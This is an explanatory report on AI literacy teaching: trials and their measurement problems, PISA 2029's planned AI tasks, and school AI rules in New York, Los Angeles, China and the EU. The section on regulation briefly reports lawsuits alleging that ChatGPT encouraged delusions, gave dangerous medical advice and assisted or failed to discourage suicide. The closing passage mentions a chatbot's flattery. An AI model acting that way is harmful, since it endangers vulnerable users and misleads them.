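A larger randomised trial suggests that a brief lesson can make people more cautious about riskier uses of AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed results from 592 Australian adults without a university education. Those who saw either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions were less inclined to ask it about higher-risk health problems than those who saw neither, but no less inclined to ask about lower-risk ones.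 The trial measured what people said they would do, so their behaviour may not have changed.

None of these studies compares lessons on how AI works with lessons on how to use it. The French workshop and the Estonian text both mixed the two, so it is unclear which part made a difference. The French pupils practised and changed what they did, while the Estonian pupils only read and became warier. This is weak evidence in favour of practice, because the lesson lengths, the tests and the pupils' ages also differed. To compare the two kinds of lesson properly, researchers would have to randomly assign classes to equal hours of one or the other, then give them all the same tasks.

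### What does an average effect of 0.89 mean?

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy*, a review published in October 2026, gives a much higher estimate. It combines 57 results from 16 articles on AI lessons in schools and finds an average effect of 0.89 SD, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 1.24.

If pupils without AI lessons average 50 marks on a test, with an SD of 10, an effect of 0.89 SD means that pupils with them average about 59. If marks follow a bell curve, the average taught pupil does better than 81 per cent of untaught pupils. The effect is nearly three times the average benefit that Strohmaier and colleagues found for chatbots in maths education, and about three times the gain in final scores in France.

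The figure probably overstates what lessons achieve, for three reasons. The first is that results from small studies are statistically significant only when the measured effect is large. With 20 pupils in each group, the difference has to be about 0.6 SD. If journals prefer significant results, as they seem to in research on AI tools, the small studies they publish will report large effects even when the true effect is modest.

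Another reason is that researchers often test exactly what they have just taught. If a course explains the term "supervised learning" and the test asks what it means, taught pupils will do far better than pupils who have never heard the phrase. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), adults on a robotics course improved clearly on the quizzes at the end of each unit, but their scores on two separate AI literacy tests did not rise significantly. The groups were small, with 13 trainees in the first, so the separate tests could have missed a real gain. Still, a review that included only the quizzes would have counted the course as a success.

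The last reason is reliance on self-report. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluates one-off workshops at three government schools mainly by how pupils rated their own knowledge and confidence before and after. It had answers from 205 pupils before the workshops and 163 afterwards. If the 42 missing pupils were less keen, average confidence could rise even if nobody had learned anything. Pupils may also say they know more because they have just had a lesson and assume they should.

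The review found no significant differences by school level, year or type of publication, and concluded that AI lessons work consistently across contexts. But 16 articles are too few to detect most such differences. The review gives good reason to believe that pupils learn something about AI when schools teach it, but much less evidence of how they will handle a chatbot's wrong answer a month later.

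### Three ways to measure AI literacy

Researchers can ask pupils how good they are, test what they know, or watch what they do.

A self-report questionnaire asks people to agree or disagree with statements about themselves. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave teachers in Taiwan items such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". Such items take seconds to answer and don't need marking. Verí (2026) notes in *Beyond AI Literacy* that 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales in a 2024 review were self-report questionnaires.

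A knowledge test has right and wrong answers. The best-known one for generative AI is GLAT, a 20-question multiple-choice test developed for university students (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024). In one question, an AI tool summarises a research paper as finding that children with more screen time tend to have shorter attention spans. Students choose whether to accept the summary, ask the tool for more details, check the summary against the paper, or have another AI tool summarise the paper. In a pilot with 200 students, 72 per cent answered correctly.

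The third kind of measure records what pupils do on a task. Clerc and colleagues, for example, offered pupils a poor prompt and recorded whether they used it. This comes closest to measuring the skill itself, but it requires a computer for each pupil, a chatbot that behaves similarly for everyone, and a way to score the written answers. In France, another AI model scored the answers after the researchers had checked a tenth of its marks against human ones.

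A knowledge test can miss whether students check summaries in practice. On the screen-time question, a student can recognise "check it against the paper" as the right answer among four options even if she has never opened a paper to check a summary. In Estonia, pupils had unlimited time for each puzzle and still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

A good knowledge test predicts some of what people can do with AI. Jin and colleagues had 83 students with health-related backgrounds interpret charts with a chatbot's help. Students who scored 1 SD higher on the GLAT knowledge test did about 0.22 SD better on the task, after allowing for their skill at reading charts and their performance without the chatbot. Students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skills did not predict their performance. Skill at reading charts was a stronger predictor than GLAT, at 0.32 SD, so knowing the subject mattered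 at least as much as knowing about AI.

Knowledge tests also go out of date. To test whether students know that a model's training data stop at a certain date, GLAT includes a question on whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. A student who has watched a chatbot search the web for this morning's share prices has good reason to disagree, but would lose the mark for doing so. Tests also lag behind tools that carry out tasks by themselves. Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise such tools, such as limiting what they can access and checking that they did what they reported.

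Cost is a poor reason to rely on self-report, since a short knowledge test can be given to millions of students. In *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy*, Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave one to almost 2.4 million students at 1,007 vocational institutions in China. The students averaged only about 3 out of 10. The test is too short to measure one student precisely, but the sample is large enough to compare groups.

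### Why do self-ratings and tests disagree?

When researchers give the same people a questionnaire and a performance test, the scores barely correlate. The table gives the correlations, the first three of which Verí collected.

| Self-ratings compared with | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI literacy test | 120 German-speaking adults | 0.21 |
| AICOS, a 51-question knowledge test | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.04 |
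| A 12-question version of AICOS | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.05 |
| A test based on classroom situations | 288 teachers in Taiwan | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Scores on science problems with a chatbot | 116 pupils in France | 0.01 |

The combined average of the first three correlations is 0.055. If self-ratings and test scores both follow bell curves, about 52 of every 100 people who rate themselves in the top half will be in the top half on the test, compared with 50 by chance. The correlation between two knowledge tests, AICOS and another, was much higher at 0.58, which corresponds to about 70 people in 100.

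The figure of 0.055 needs some caution because one research group ran all three studies with versions of the same questionnaire. The Taiwanese teachers completed different measures, and their correlations were only slightly higher. The French questionnaire is a less direct comparison because it covered trust in ChatGPT and its usefulness as well as knowing its limits. Pupils' scores on it didn't predict whether they would reject poor prompts or ask follow-up questions either.

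*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), the paper that introduced AICOS, notes that psychologists have found weak links between what people know and what they think they know in many other fields. One likely reason is that people have no common standard to measure themselves against. A pupil who rates herself "skilled" at using AI may be comparing herself with her grandmother, and her classmate with a cousin who writes software. A chatbot's fluent replies also give users few signs of their own mistakes.

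Self-reports and tests may also measure different things. A teacher who agrees that he is always cautious about misusing AI is describing an attitude, and he could be sincere without knowing how a chatbot invents a source. On some tests, knowing technical vocabulary raises the score. Zhang and colleagues criticise GLAT for including technical terms that most schoolteachers have no reason to know.

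Some people overrate their AI literacy and others underrate it. Among the teachers in Taiwan, 43 of the 288 rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, and 59 gave themselves low ratings but scored close to the average. Researchers therefore cannot fix the ratings with a simple correction, such as subtracting the same amount from each one. This weakens the comparisons of self-rated AI literacy among Italian adults.

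AI training may make some people more likely to overrate their skills. Zhang and colleagues conclude that teachers who had already learned about AI judged themselves more accurately. But when they analysed trained and untrained teachers separately, they found a group that overrated itself only among the trained teachers. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a similar pattern in another study, where people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more. A course could therefore raise pupils' confidence faster than their skill, and a self-rating questionnaire at the end would make the course look successful.

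### Has any lesson narrowed a gap?

None of these studies shows that AI literacy teaching narrows a gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students. To protect pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues collected no background information except year group, so they could not check which social groups gained most. The October 2026 review compared school levels but not social groups. Ayre and colleagues showed that people without degrees can learn from a brief lesson, but their trial included no graduates, so they could not tell whether graduates would have learned more.

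The closest evidence comes from comparing schools. In the Chinese vocational survey, students scored higher at institutions that were better prepared for AI, and teachers' confidence in teaching with AI accounted for part of the link. This fits the idea that schools pass on AI literacy, but Guan and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and better-prepared institutions may attract stronger students. If the link is causal, it is a reason to expect gaps to widen unless governments help the least prepared schools first.

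Measuring a change in the gap between richer and poorer pupils also takes a larger study than measuring the average effect. If half the pupils in a trial come from poorer families, the estimate of the lesson's effect in each half is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the estimate for everyone, because it uses half as many pupils. The change in the gap is the difference between these two effects, and subtracting one from the other multiplies the uncertainty by 1.4 again, making it twice that of the average effect. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many pupils, so a study like the French one would need about 460 to measure a change in the gap as precisely as it measured the average, and more if it assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils.

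### What will PISA 2029 measure?

Two surveys at the end of the decade should provide the first large international comparison of students' AI skills based on performance. The IEA (2025), an association that runs international studies of schooling, will include AI tasks for 13- and 14-year-olds in its 2028 study of computer skills. A year later, PISA will test 15-year-olds in Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL). Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports that more than 90 countries and economies will take part in that round of PISA.

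*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of the test's design. It lists five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, accessing and using digital content, analysing and evaluating it, taking part and collaborating, and creating. Analysing and creating would each get a quarter of the testing time. Students would answer short questions and work through longer tasks on a simulated computer with a browser, a chat program and AI tools. The draft gives a good reason for the longer tasks: students' choices in an abstract multiple-choice question may differ from what they would really do.

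In one short task, "Flag the Ad/AI", students decide whether an image is an advertisement or whether AI made it, and explain why. In another, "To Use AI or Not?", they choose the situations in which they would use a chatbot. In the longest example, students act as journalists checking a news story. They search a simulated web, compare sources and report whether the story is accurate, with links to support their decision.

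Some of these tasks will be hard to score fairly. As image generators improve, even an expert may be unable to tell by eye that AI made a picture, and students would then have to guess. To score "To Use AI or Not?", the OECD must decide which uses are sensible. One possible situation in the draft is practising a concept, and the experiments on learning suggest that the right answer depends on whether the chatbot explains the concept or does the exercise.

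The test will show little about whether students understand how AI works. Piacentini (2025), in *Shaping Future Success*, explains that thinking about training data and design decisions is harder to capture in a large-scale assessment and falls outside MAIL. The test also combines AI literacy with media literacy. In the news story example, students might not use an AI tool until an optional last step, when they write a social media post. A country could score high by teaching source-checking well, even if its schools taught nothing about AI. To study AI literacy specifically, researchers would need the OECD to report results for the AI tasks separately.

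PISA also surveys students' backgrounds, so MAIL could show whether richer students judge AI output better, based on a test rather than self-ratings. The draft includes questions on how much students have learned about AI at school, which would show whether the teaching goes to those who need it most. MAIL could not show that the teaching works, because schools that teach more about AI may differ in many other ways. Because 2029 is the first round, it also could not show whether a gap is growing or shrinking.

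The most useful comparison may be with scores in reading, the main subject of PISA 2029. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues write that students cannot be expected to think critically about media and AI unless they read fluently and have a solid grounding in other subjects, so poorer students may score lower on MAIL simply because they read less well. Comparing richer and poorer students with the same reading scores would show whether reading ability fully explains any gap on the AI tasks.

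## Why are governments regulating AI use in schools, and what do the rules require?

Governments are already regulating AI in schools, before PISA 2029 measures what pupils can do with it. Some rules limit pupils' use of AI, some place duties on schools and their suppliers, and others require schools to teach pupils or train staff. New York City's policy does all of this. The differences matter for the argument about a new divide, because keeping chatbots out of a classroom does not by itself spread understanding of them.

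### Where the pressure comes from

The first rules were a response to cheating. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City followed in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. The bans did not last. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace ChatGPT, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a looser policy.

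Politicians now talk more about lost learning. In the transcript of New York's September announcement, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani argues that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". He adds that he has seen no study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, except research sponsored by companies that stand to profit.

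The lack of proof that AI helps pupils is a reason for caution, but not evidence of harm. Walker and colleagues found hardly any rigorous studies of pupils using AI in American schools, so such proof would be scarce whether or not AI helps. The clearest evidence of harm comes from Bastani and colleagues' experiment with high school pupils in Turkey, and New York allows pupils of that age to use some AI.

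Privacy worries parents and officials too. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University calls generative AI's reliance on data a red flag for student privacy.

The most serious complaints concern harm to children outside lessons. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

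The October suits came after New York and Los Angeles made their decisions in September, but campaigners there already had similar fears. A New York teacher told Mills Rodrigo that high school students should also face tighter limits because chatbots can endanger vulnerable teenagers. School rules can do little about this danger, since a lonely teenager is more likely to confide in a chatbot on her phone at night than on a classroom laptop.

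Many officials also regret how slowly they acted on social media. Jabari Brisport, a New York state senator and former maths teacher, said the state had more than a decade of evidence about smartphones and social media before it banned phones in schools, and that he was glad it was not waiting as long over AI. The same regret can also support teaching children about AI early, which a ban does not do. ABC News reports that schools want to avoid repeating the mistake of letting children explore social media without learning about addictive algorithms.

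Parents have pressed officials to act on these worries. In March 2026 New York City proposed a traffic-light system that left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. After a backlash, the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft "missed the mark". More than half of the City Council signed a letter urging officials to halt the expansion of AI in classrooms, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*. Fortune (2026) reports that campaigners wanted a two-year pause and the city settled on one year. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

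### Limits on pupils' use

New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, both announced limits on AI use in schools on 2 September 2026. China's Ministry of Education had set limits by stage of schooling in May 2025, in its guidelines on generative AI in primary and secondary schools.

| Place | Pupils | What they may do with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Pre-school to eighth grade (up to about age 14) | Nothing, apart from exceptions such as assistive technology |
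| New York City | High school | Use approved tools under a teacher's supervision, in pilots and career courses |
| Los Angeles | All | Nothing on district devices |
| China | Primary | Use it with a teacher in class, but not use open-ended tools alone |
| China | Lower secondary | Explore it in moderation and analyse the logic of its output |
| China | Upper secondary | Use it for inquiry projects that draw on how the technology works |

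New York's moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Mamdani compares AI to a stove, which is too dangerous for a six-year-old but which a sixteen-year-old should learn to use. The city will switch off the AI in more than 38 programs that schools already had, or remove the programs. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

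In high schools, up to 50,000 students can join one of five pilots, or about one in six if the remaining third of pupils is roughly 300,000. One pilot tool guides students through maths problems for no more than 20 minutes a week and prompts them to explain their reasoning. In this respect, it is more like the tutor in the Turkish experiment than the plain chatbot.

The Los Angeles moratorium is broader and less formal. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that administrators imposed it on their own authority, citing the school board's June vote to limit screen time, and that some board members learned of it at a committee meeting. Software now blocks generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). Teachers can still use it. The district has no rule for students' own devices, but it can track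 what students do on them while logged in to a school account.

The moratorium replaced a policy that let Los Angeles pupils aged 13 or over use approved AI tools after they completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. A committee is to recommend new rules by the end of the school year.

China's limits are looser than New York's for young children but stricter about homework. Chinese teachers can use generative tools with primary pupils in class, while New York keeps these tools from pupils until they are about 14. The Chinese guidelines also forbid pupils to copy AI output into homework or exam answers, and ask education authorities to draw up lists of approved tools.

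Such limits are difficult to enforce because so much ordinary software now includes generative AI. Victor Lee of Stanford University told Klein that even the predictive text in an email program may use it. Los Angeles tells pupils not to interact with the AI summary that Google Search puts above its results, but pupils can't undo having read it. New York's announcement included no penalty for pupils who break the rules. When asked about punishment, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry out the policy.

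Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that because AI is everywhere, schools should not try to ban it. She has a point, since blocking a chatbot from writing an essay in class is useful even if predictive text gets through. Clancy and Jones also hope that restrictions will push companies to make safer products for schools. Large districts have some power to make this happen, because a company that wants to sell to New York's schools now has to let them turn its AI off.

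### Guidance that leaves the decision to schools

Most American states advise schools on AI but do not restrict them. ABC News counted 37 states with official AI guidance by August 2026. Districts can ignore this guidance. Most of the principals Campos and Singleton surveyed said their school had no written policy on generative AI. Ohio's 2025 budget law went further, requiring every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but it let districts decide much of the content.

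Washington State's *Human-Centered AI Guidance for K-12 Public Schools* (2024) is a good example of what such texts contain. It tells teachers and pupils to work in the order "human, AI, human", in which a person starts with a question, the AI responds, and a person then checks, edits and makes sense of the result. It also gives teachers a five-step scale for assignments:

1. No help from AI.
2. AI for brainstorming, with the pupil writing everything herself.
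3. AI help with drafting, which the pupil then revises substantially.
4. Work that the pupil creates together with AI, with her own judgement guiding it.
5. AI as a co-creator, used extensively.

To use the scale, a teacher has to decide what an assignment is for. If an essay is meant to teach pupils to build an argument, brainstorming with AI could deprive them of that practice, so step 1 makes sense even though step 2 sounds harmless. The weakness is that teachers can't see which step a pupil followed at home. A pupil who uses step 5 when the teacher set step 2 will often hand in a better essay, so honest pupils may lose marks.

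The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) update its 2022 advice for teachers in Europe. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, the guidelines are not binding and cover pupils' data, generative AI and human oversight. They also explain the EU's AI Act, which does bind schools.

### Grading, admissions and pupils' data

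Some rules govern what schools and their suppliers do with AI. New York City school staff may use it to plan lessons but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide on placement, promotion or graduation, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. State law requires every supplier to sign an agreement on how it handles student information and explain what data it collects. The city's standard software review checks privacy and security, but its plans to check for bias and for whether a tool teaches anything are at an earlier stage, so a program can pass the review without being shown to teach anything.

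The EU allows AI in grading and admissions but treats it as high-risk. The AI Act applies this category to systems meant to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, judge what level of education they should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Schools must follow the supplier's instructions, keep records, tell students when such a system helps make decisions about them, and assign someone with the necessary competence and training to oversee it.

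These duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in education, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Suppliers can keep selling a type of grading software that was lawfully on the market before that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as they do not significantly change its design. Students applying to university in autumn 2027 will therefore have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable.

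Since February 2025, a separate part of the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from people's faces or voices in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A school cannot, for example, use AI to judge from camera footage whether pupils are bored.

A general chatbot is harder to classify. It is not automatically high-risk, because its maker does not sell it as a grading tool. But under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A school that uses a general chatbot to mark exams may therefore have heavier obligations than one that buys marking software. A tool that only tidies the wording of a teacher's own comments would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that merely improve work a person has already done.

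### Does the EU require schools to teach AI literacy?

The AI Act's AI literacy duty covers staff, not pupils. The original Article 4, which took effect on 2 February 2025, required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It would have removed the duty on organisations and asked the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy instead. According to the final law's recitals, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

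In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for amendments that kept an obligation to help improve staff AI literacy rather than drop it, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The amendments also asked governments to support AI literacy in the wider population. Parliament approved the text it had agreed with national governments on 16 June, and the new law took effect on 27 July.

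The final wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The new Article 4 omits the line about the wider population and calls only for governments to help organisations meet their own duty.

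The two versions differ less than the political argument suggests, because the original duty already required only best efforts. Suppose a school sends 40 teachers to a one-hour webinar and ten of them learn nothing. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether those ten knew enough, whereas the new wording requires the school to show that it took measures suited to its staff and to how it uses AI.

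Schools fall under Article 4 if they use AI in their work. The Act defines a "deployer" to include public authorities and other bodies that use an AI system under their authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A school that licenses a chatbot for lessons or buys AI software to spot struggling pupils is a deployer. The position is less clear when a teacher plans lessons with a chatbot on her own account, which is professional use but may not be under the school's authority.

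The duty under Article 4 covers teachers, office staff and contractors who operate AI for the school. It does not require the school to teach pupils about AI, because pupils use it for their own learning and not on the school's behalf. The article covers pupils only indirectly, by requiring a school to consider the people on whom it will use AI when it decides what its staff need to know.

In practice, a school needs to give staff suitable training and keep a record of it. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises organisations to document training and awareness work but says they need not certify individuals. The Commission's May 2025 advice, published under the original duty, is still a sensible outline for training. According to the National Law Review, it suggests covering what AI is, how it works, which AI the organisation uses, and its opportunities and dangers. A school could spend an afternoon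 on which tools it has approved, how chatbots invent sources, what staff must never type in about a pupil, and who checks the results.

An afternoon of training may not change anything. In Peru, teachers in the laptop programme received more training than other teachers but had no better digital skills. A school could meet the new Article 4 with training that has as little effect. From December 2027, a stricter rule will require schools that use high-risk AI systems to have competent people overseeing those systems.

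The Digital Omnibus law has one link to the classroom, in its explanatory text, which suggests that governments could draw on the AILit Framework when they help organisations train staff. A framework written for children may therefore shape how adults are trained, while the AI Act leaves national governments to decide whether to teach it to children.

### Federal policy in the United States

The US federal government promotes AI education but can't require it, because federal law bars it from controlling what schools teach. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, which created a White House task force and a national competition for student AI projects. It also told officials to seek partnerships with companies and others on AI literacy materials for schools, and asked the Department of Education to prioritize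 AI in grants for training teachers.

Much of what followed the order was encouragement. By the end of June 2025, more than 60 companies and organisations had signed a White House pledge to offer schools materials, tools or training. In July, the Department of Education told schools that they could spend existing federal grants on AI, such as for tutoring or teaching materials, if they followed the usual rules. The Labor Department published its AI literacy framework in February 2026. The order provided no new money, and within weeks of issuing it, the administration had withdrawn the federal money for internet access and digital training.

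Federal policy has since allowed restrictions. In August 2026, the Department of Education urged schools not to confuse educational technology with consumer technology, but said that limiting devices was a local decision, K-12 Dive reports. Weeks later, New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums, which did not violate any federal rule.

### Do restrictions at school narrow the divide or widen it?

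Pupils can still use chatbots at home. Asked about cheating there, Samuels said New York would help teachers combat it and that conversations with parents were important. Ross (2026) argues in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that teaching pupils when to use AI may matter more than restricting it, because schools control its use only on campus.

One argument that restrictions will widen the divide is that if schools stop guiding pupils, they will depend on their families for guidance, and richer families give more of it. In the Pew survey by McClain and colleagues, richer parents were more likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots. A ban on school devices also most affects pupils whose only computer is a school laptop, although they may still have a chatbot on their phones.

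The opposing argument, for keeping chatbots out of classrooms, is based on the same Pew survey, in which poorer teenagers reported doing more of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help than richer ones did. Pew's question doesn't show how much of that help consists of the chatbot doing the work for them. If much of it does, poorer pupils lose the most practice, and a classroom without chatbots restores some of it. The Turkish experiment suggests that this loss can occur.

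Both arguments depend on what pupils were doing with AI at school before the ban. A pupil probably loses little when a school takes away an unsupervised chatbot, and she may benefit. She loses more if the tool came with lessons on how to use it, especially if she would not get those lessons at home. Los Angeles required such lessons, so its pupils may lose more from a ban than pupils in New York, where the ban replaced a system that Mamdani says had no central guidance. It isn't known how well Los Angeles schools taught the lessons.

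Both cities can keep teaching about AI while they restrict the tools. New York requires every high school student to complete two 45-minute AI literacy modules this year, about a quarter of Beijing's annual minimum. It has no such requirement for younger pupils, but twelve-year-olds in Brooklyn could still do the lesson that uses a die to explain false answers, because it needs no AI tool and so doesn't break the moratorium. Pupils at a restricted school that taught such lessons might understand chatbots better than pupils who were given accounts without any explanation.

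No results yet settle the question. A New York group of educators, parents, students and others will report on the moratorium in April 2027, before the school year ends. Because the ban covers every pupil up to eighth grade, the city has no unrestricted schools for comparison. It would have to compare its pupils with those in similar districts, test them without AI, and separate the results by family income.

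The city could learn more from the high school pilots. Any school may apply, so the schools that take part will probably be those with keen staff, and simply comparing them with the rest would make the tools look more effective than they are. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery, as Peru did with its laptops, and give the same test to the classes that were chosen and those that were not.

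## Should AI literacy be a goal for every school?

In autumn 2024 California became the first American state to require AI literacy teaching by law, and several others have followed, according to the TeachLab podcast episode *AI Literacy Part 1 "Where Angels Fear to Tread" with Sam Wineburg* (2026). Besides the equality argument, supporters say that AI literacy prepares pupils for work, helps citizens judge decisions about AI, and protects people from deception and dependence. These reasons could hold even if AI did not widen any gaps, but each would require different lessons.

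### Work, citizenship and protection

Alan Milburn's November review of young people and work recommends that the British government make training in AI skills available to every young person, especially where AI is most likely to disrupt jobs (quoted in Donald, 2026, *AI and Inequalities in Schools*). Preparing students for work is mostly a reason to teach them to use AI, because employers want people who can get good work out of the tools. Dasey argues in *Skill With AI is More About Critical Doing Than Critical Thinking* that most AI literacy frameworks cover how to evaluate AI's output but neglect how to direct its work.

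The argument that AI literacy prepares pupils for work is weakest for younger ones. Most eleven-year-olds will not start full-time work before 2033, and today's tools will have long since been replaced by then. A short course at 18 would probably prepare them better. AI skills may also pay less than pupils expect, partly because a skill that every applicant has gives none of them an advantage, even if it makes them all more productive. According to KU News' *Higher education needs ‘AI literacy’ when integrating such technology, article argues*, Sean Kamperman and Harvey Graff call it a myth that AI literacy is a sure path to economic security. Graff, a historian, made a similar argument about reading and writing in his 1979 book *The Literacy Myth*.

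For citizenship, understanding AI matters more than knowing how to use it. Suppose a town council is considering software that flags fraudulent benefit claims. The seller says it catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest claims. If 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the software would flag 90 frauds and 495 honest claims, so about 85 per cent of the people it flags would have done nothing wrong. A resident who can work this out can ask the council what will happen to the people wrongly flagged, even if she doesn't know how to write a prompt.

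Citizens also have to judge who bears the burdens of AI. At the Indian Community School, a private intertribal school in Wisconsin, pupils investigate the data centres that companies are building in the region. In *Finding Our Way Forward*, Morales lists the questions they ask, such as who benefits, who bears the environmental burden, and whether Native Nations had a meaningful say. Few of these questions require technical knowledge of AI, but pupils need to know that AI depends on land, water and power.

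Protecting people from AI's harms mainly requires judgement. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues warn that AI lets criminals automate phishing and produce convincing fakes, and that marginalised groups are more vulnerable to cyber-attacks. If a scammer clones a boy's voice and phones his grandmother for money, knowing how the software works will help her less than the habit of hanging up and calling him back. Dependence is a different danger, because nobody has to deceive the user. A pupil who knows how a chatbot works may still ask it to do her thinking. Lessons on judgement could teach her when to stop, but she may already know, as some of the Middlebury students did.

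### Does checking AI depend on knowing the subject?

Hendrick argues against teaching AI literacy as a goal of its own. He relies on the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham, who argues that critical thinking is not a general skill that people can learn once and apply to anything. To think critically about climate policy, for example, people have to know something about climate and economics. Hendrick extends this to AI, arguing that understanding how it works takes mathematics and computer science, and that writing well with it takes knowledge of writing. Schools already teach these subjects, so he wants them to teach them well.

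Chalkbeat's *In the era of AI, schools want students to think critically* (2026) describes a training day that the National Academy for AI Instruction held for New York teachers. The teachers practised prompting and discussed the risk that students would outsource their thinking, but heard little about how critical thinking depends on facts. One instructor said this was because teachers already know they have to teach their subjects. Looking facts up does not fully replace knowing them, because someone who has to look up too much at once loses track of the new facts.

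Knowledge also helps pupils notice errors that they can't find by checking each statement. Suppose a chatbot explains the causes of the First World War and leaves out the alliances between the great powers. A pupil could verify every sentence and find nothing wrong. She will notice the omission only if she already knows about the alliances, or reads an account that includes them.

Subject knowledge is necessary but not always enough. In a 2019 study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how historians, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact-checkers judged websites. The historians all had doctorates, but official-looking logos and web addresses often fooled both them and the students. The fact-checkers did better because they quickly left the page to read about it in other sources. The historians had not learned this web-specific skill through years of studying history.

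Something similar may be true of chatbots. In Jin and colleagues' study, skill at reading charts mattered most, but knowledge of generative AI still helped. Hendrick partly concedes the point. He wants students to learn how training data shape a system's outputs, which few existing subjects cover, and to practise applying that knowledge to real situations. The disagreement is more about whether these things need a new name and their own place in the timetable than about whether pupils should learn them.

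### Will the lessons go out of date?

Hendrick also calls AI literacy "a moving target". Morales, who develops an AI literacy curriculum, similarly writes that schools often draft policies for tools that will have changed by the time anyone approves the policies.

Schools' experience with web literacy is a reason for caution. In *What past education technology failures can teach us*, Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalls teaching high school students, starting in 2003, to judge a website by its own features, such as its citations and "about" page. Teachers told students to trust .org addresses and avoid Wikipedia. A study by Wineburg and McGrew found that novices using these methods did very badly. Reich thinks today's AI literacy frameworks have about as much evidence behind them as those methods had.

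The checklists would have been poor in 2003 too, so the problem in this example is that the advice was untested rather than outdated. The remedy is to test lessons before spreading them, which Reich expects to take a decade or more. In the meantime, he wants teachers to run small experiments and compare pupils' new work with work from before AI, such as lab reports from 2022. That comparison could mislead teachers, since a new report may be better only because AI helped with it. They would learn more by comparing what pupils can do without AI.

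Lessons built on a chatbot's visible flaws become outdated fastest. In *‘Just Say No’ Didn’t Keep Teens Off Drugs*, Nurenberg (2026) describes several he uses in high school English. His students search AI summaries of novels for mistakes and omissions, and pick out the empty phrases in AI-written essays. When they include a chatbot in a class discussion, its repetition and flattery soon irritate them. He reports that they lose their awe of AI and stop seeing it as a time-saver, because checking for its flaws takes so long.

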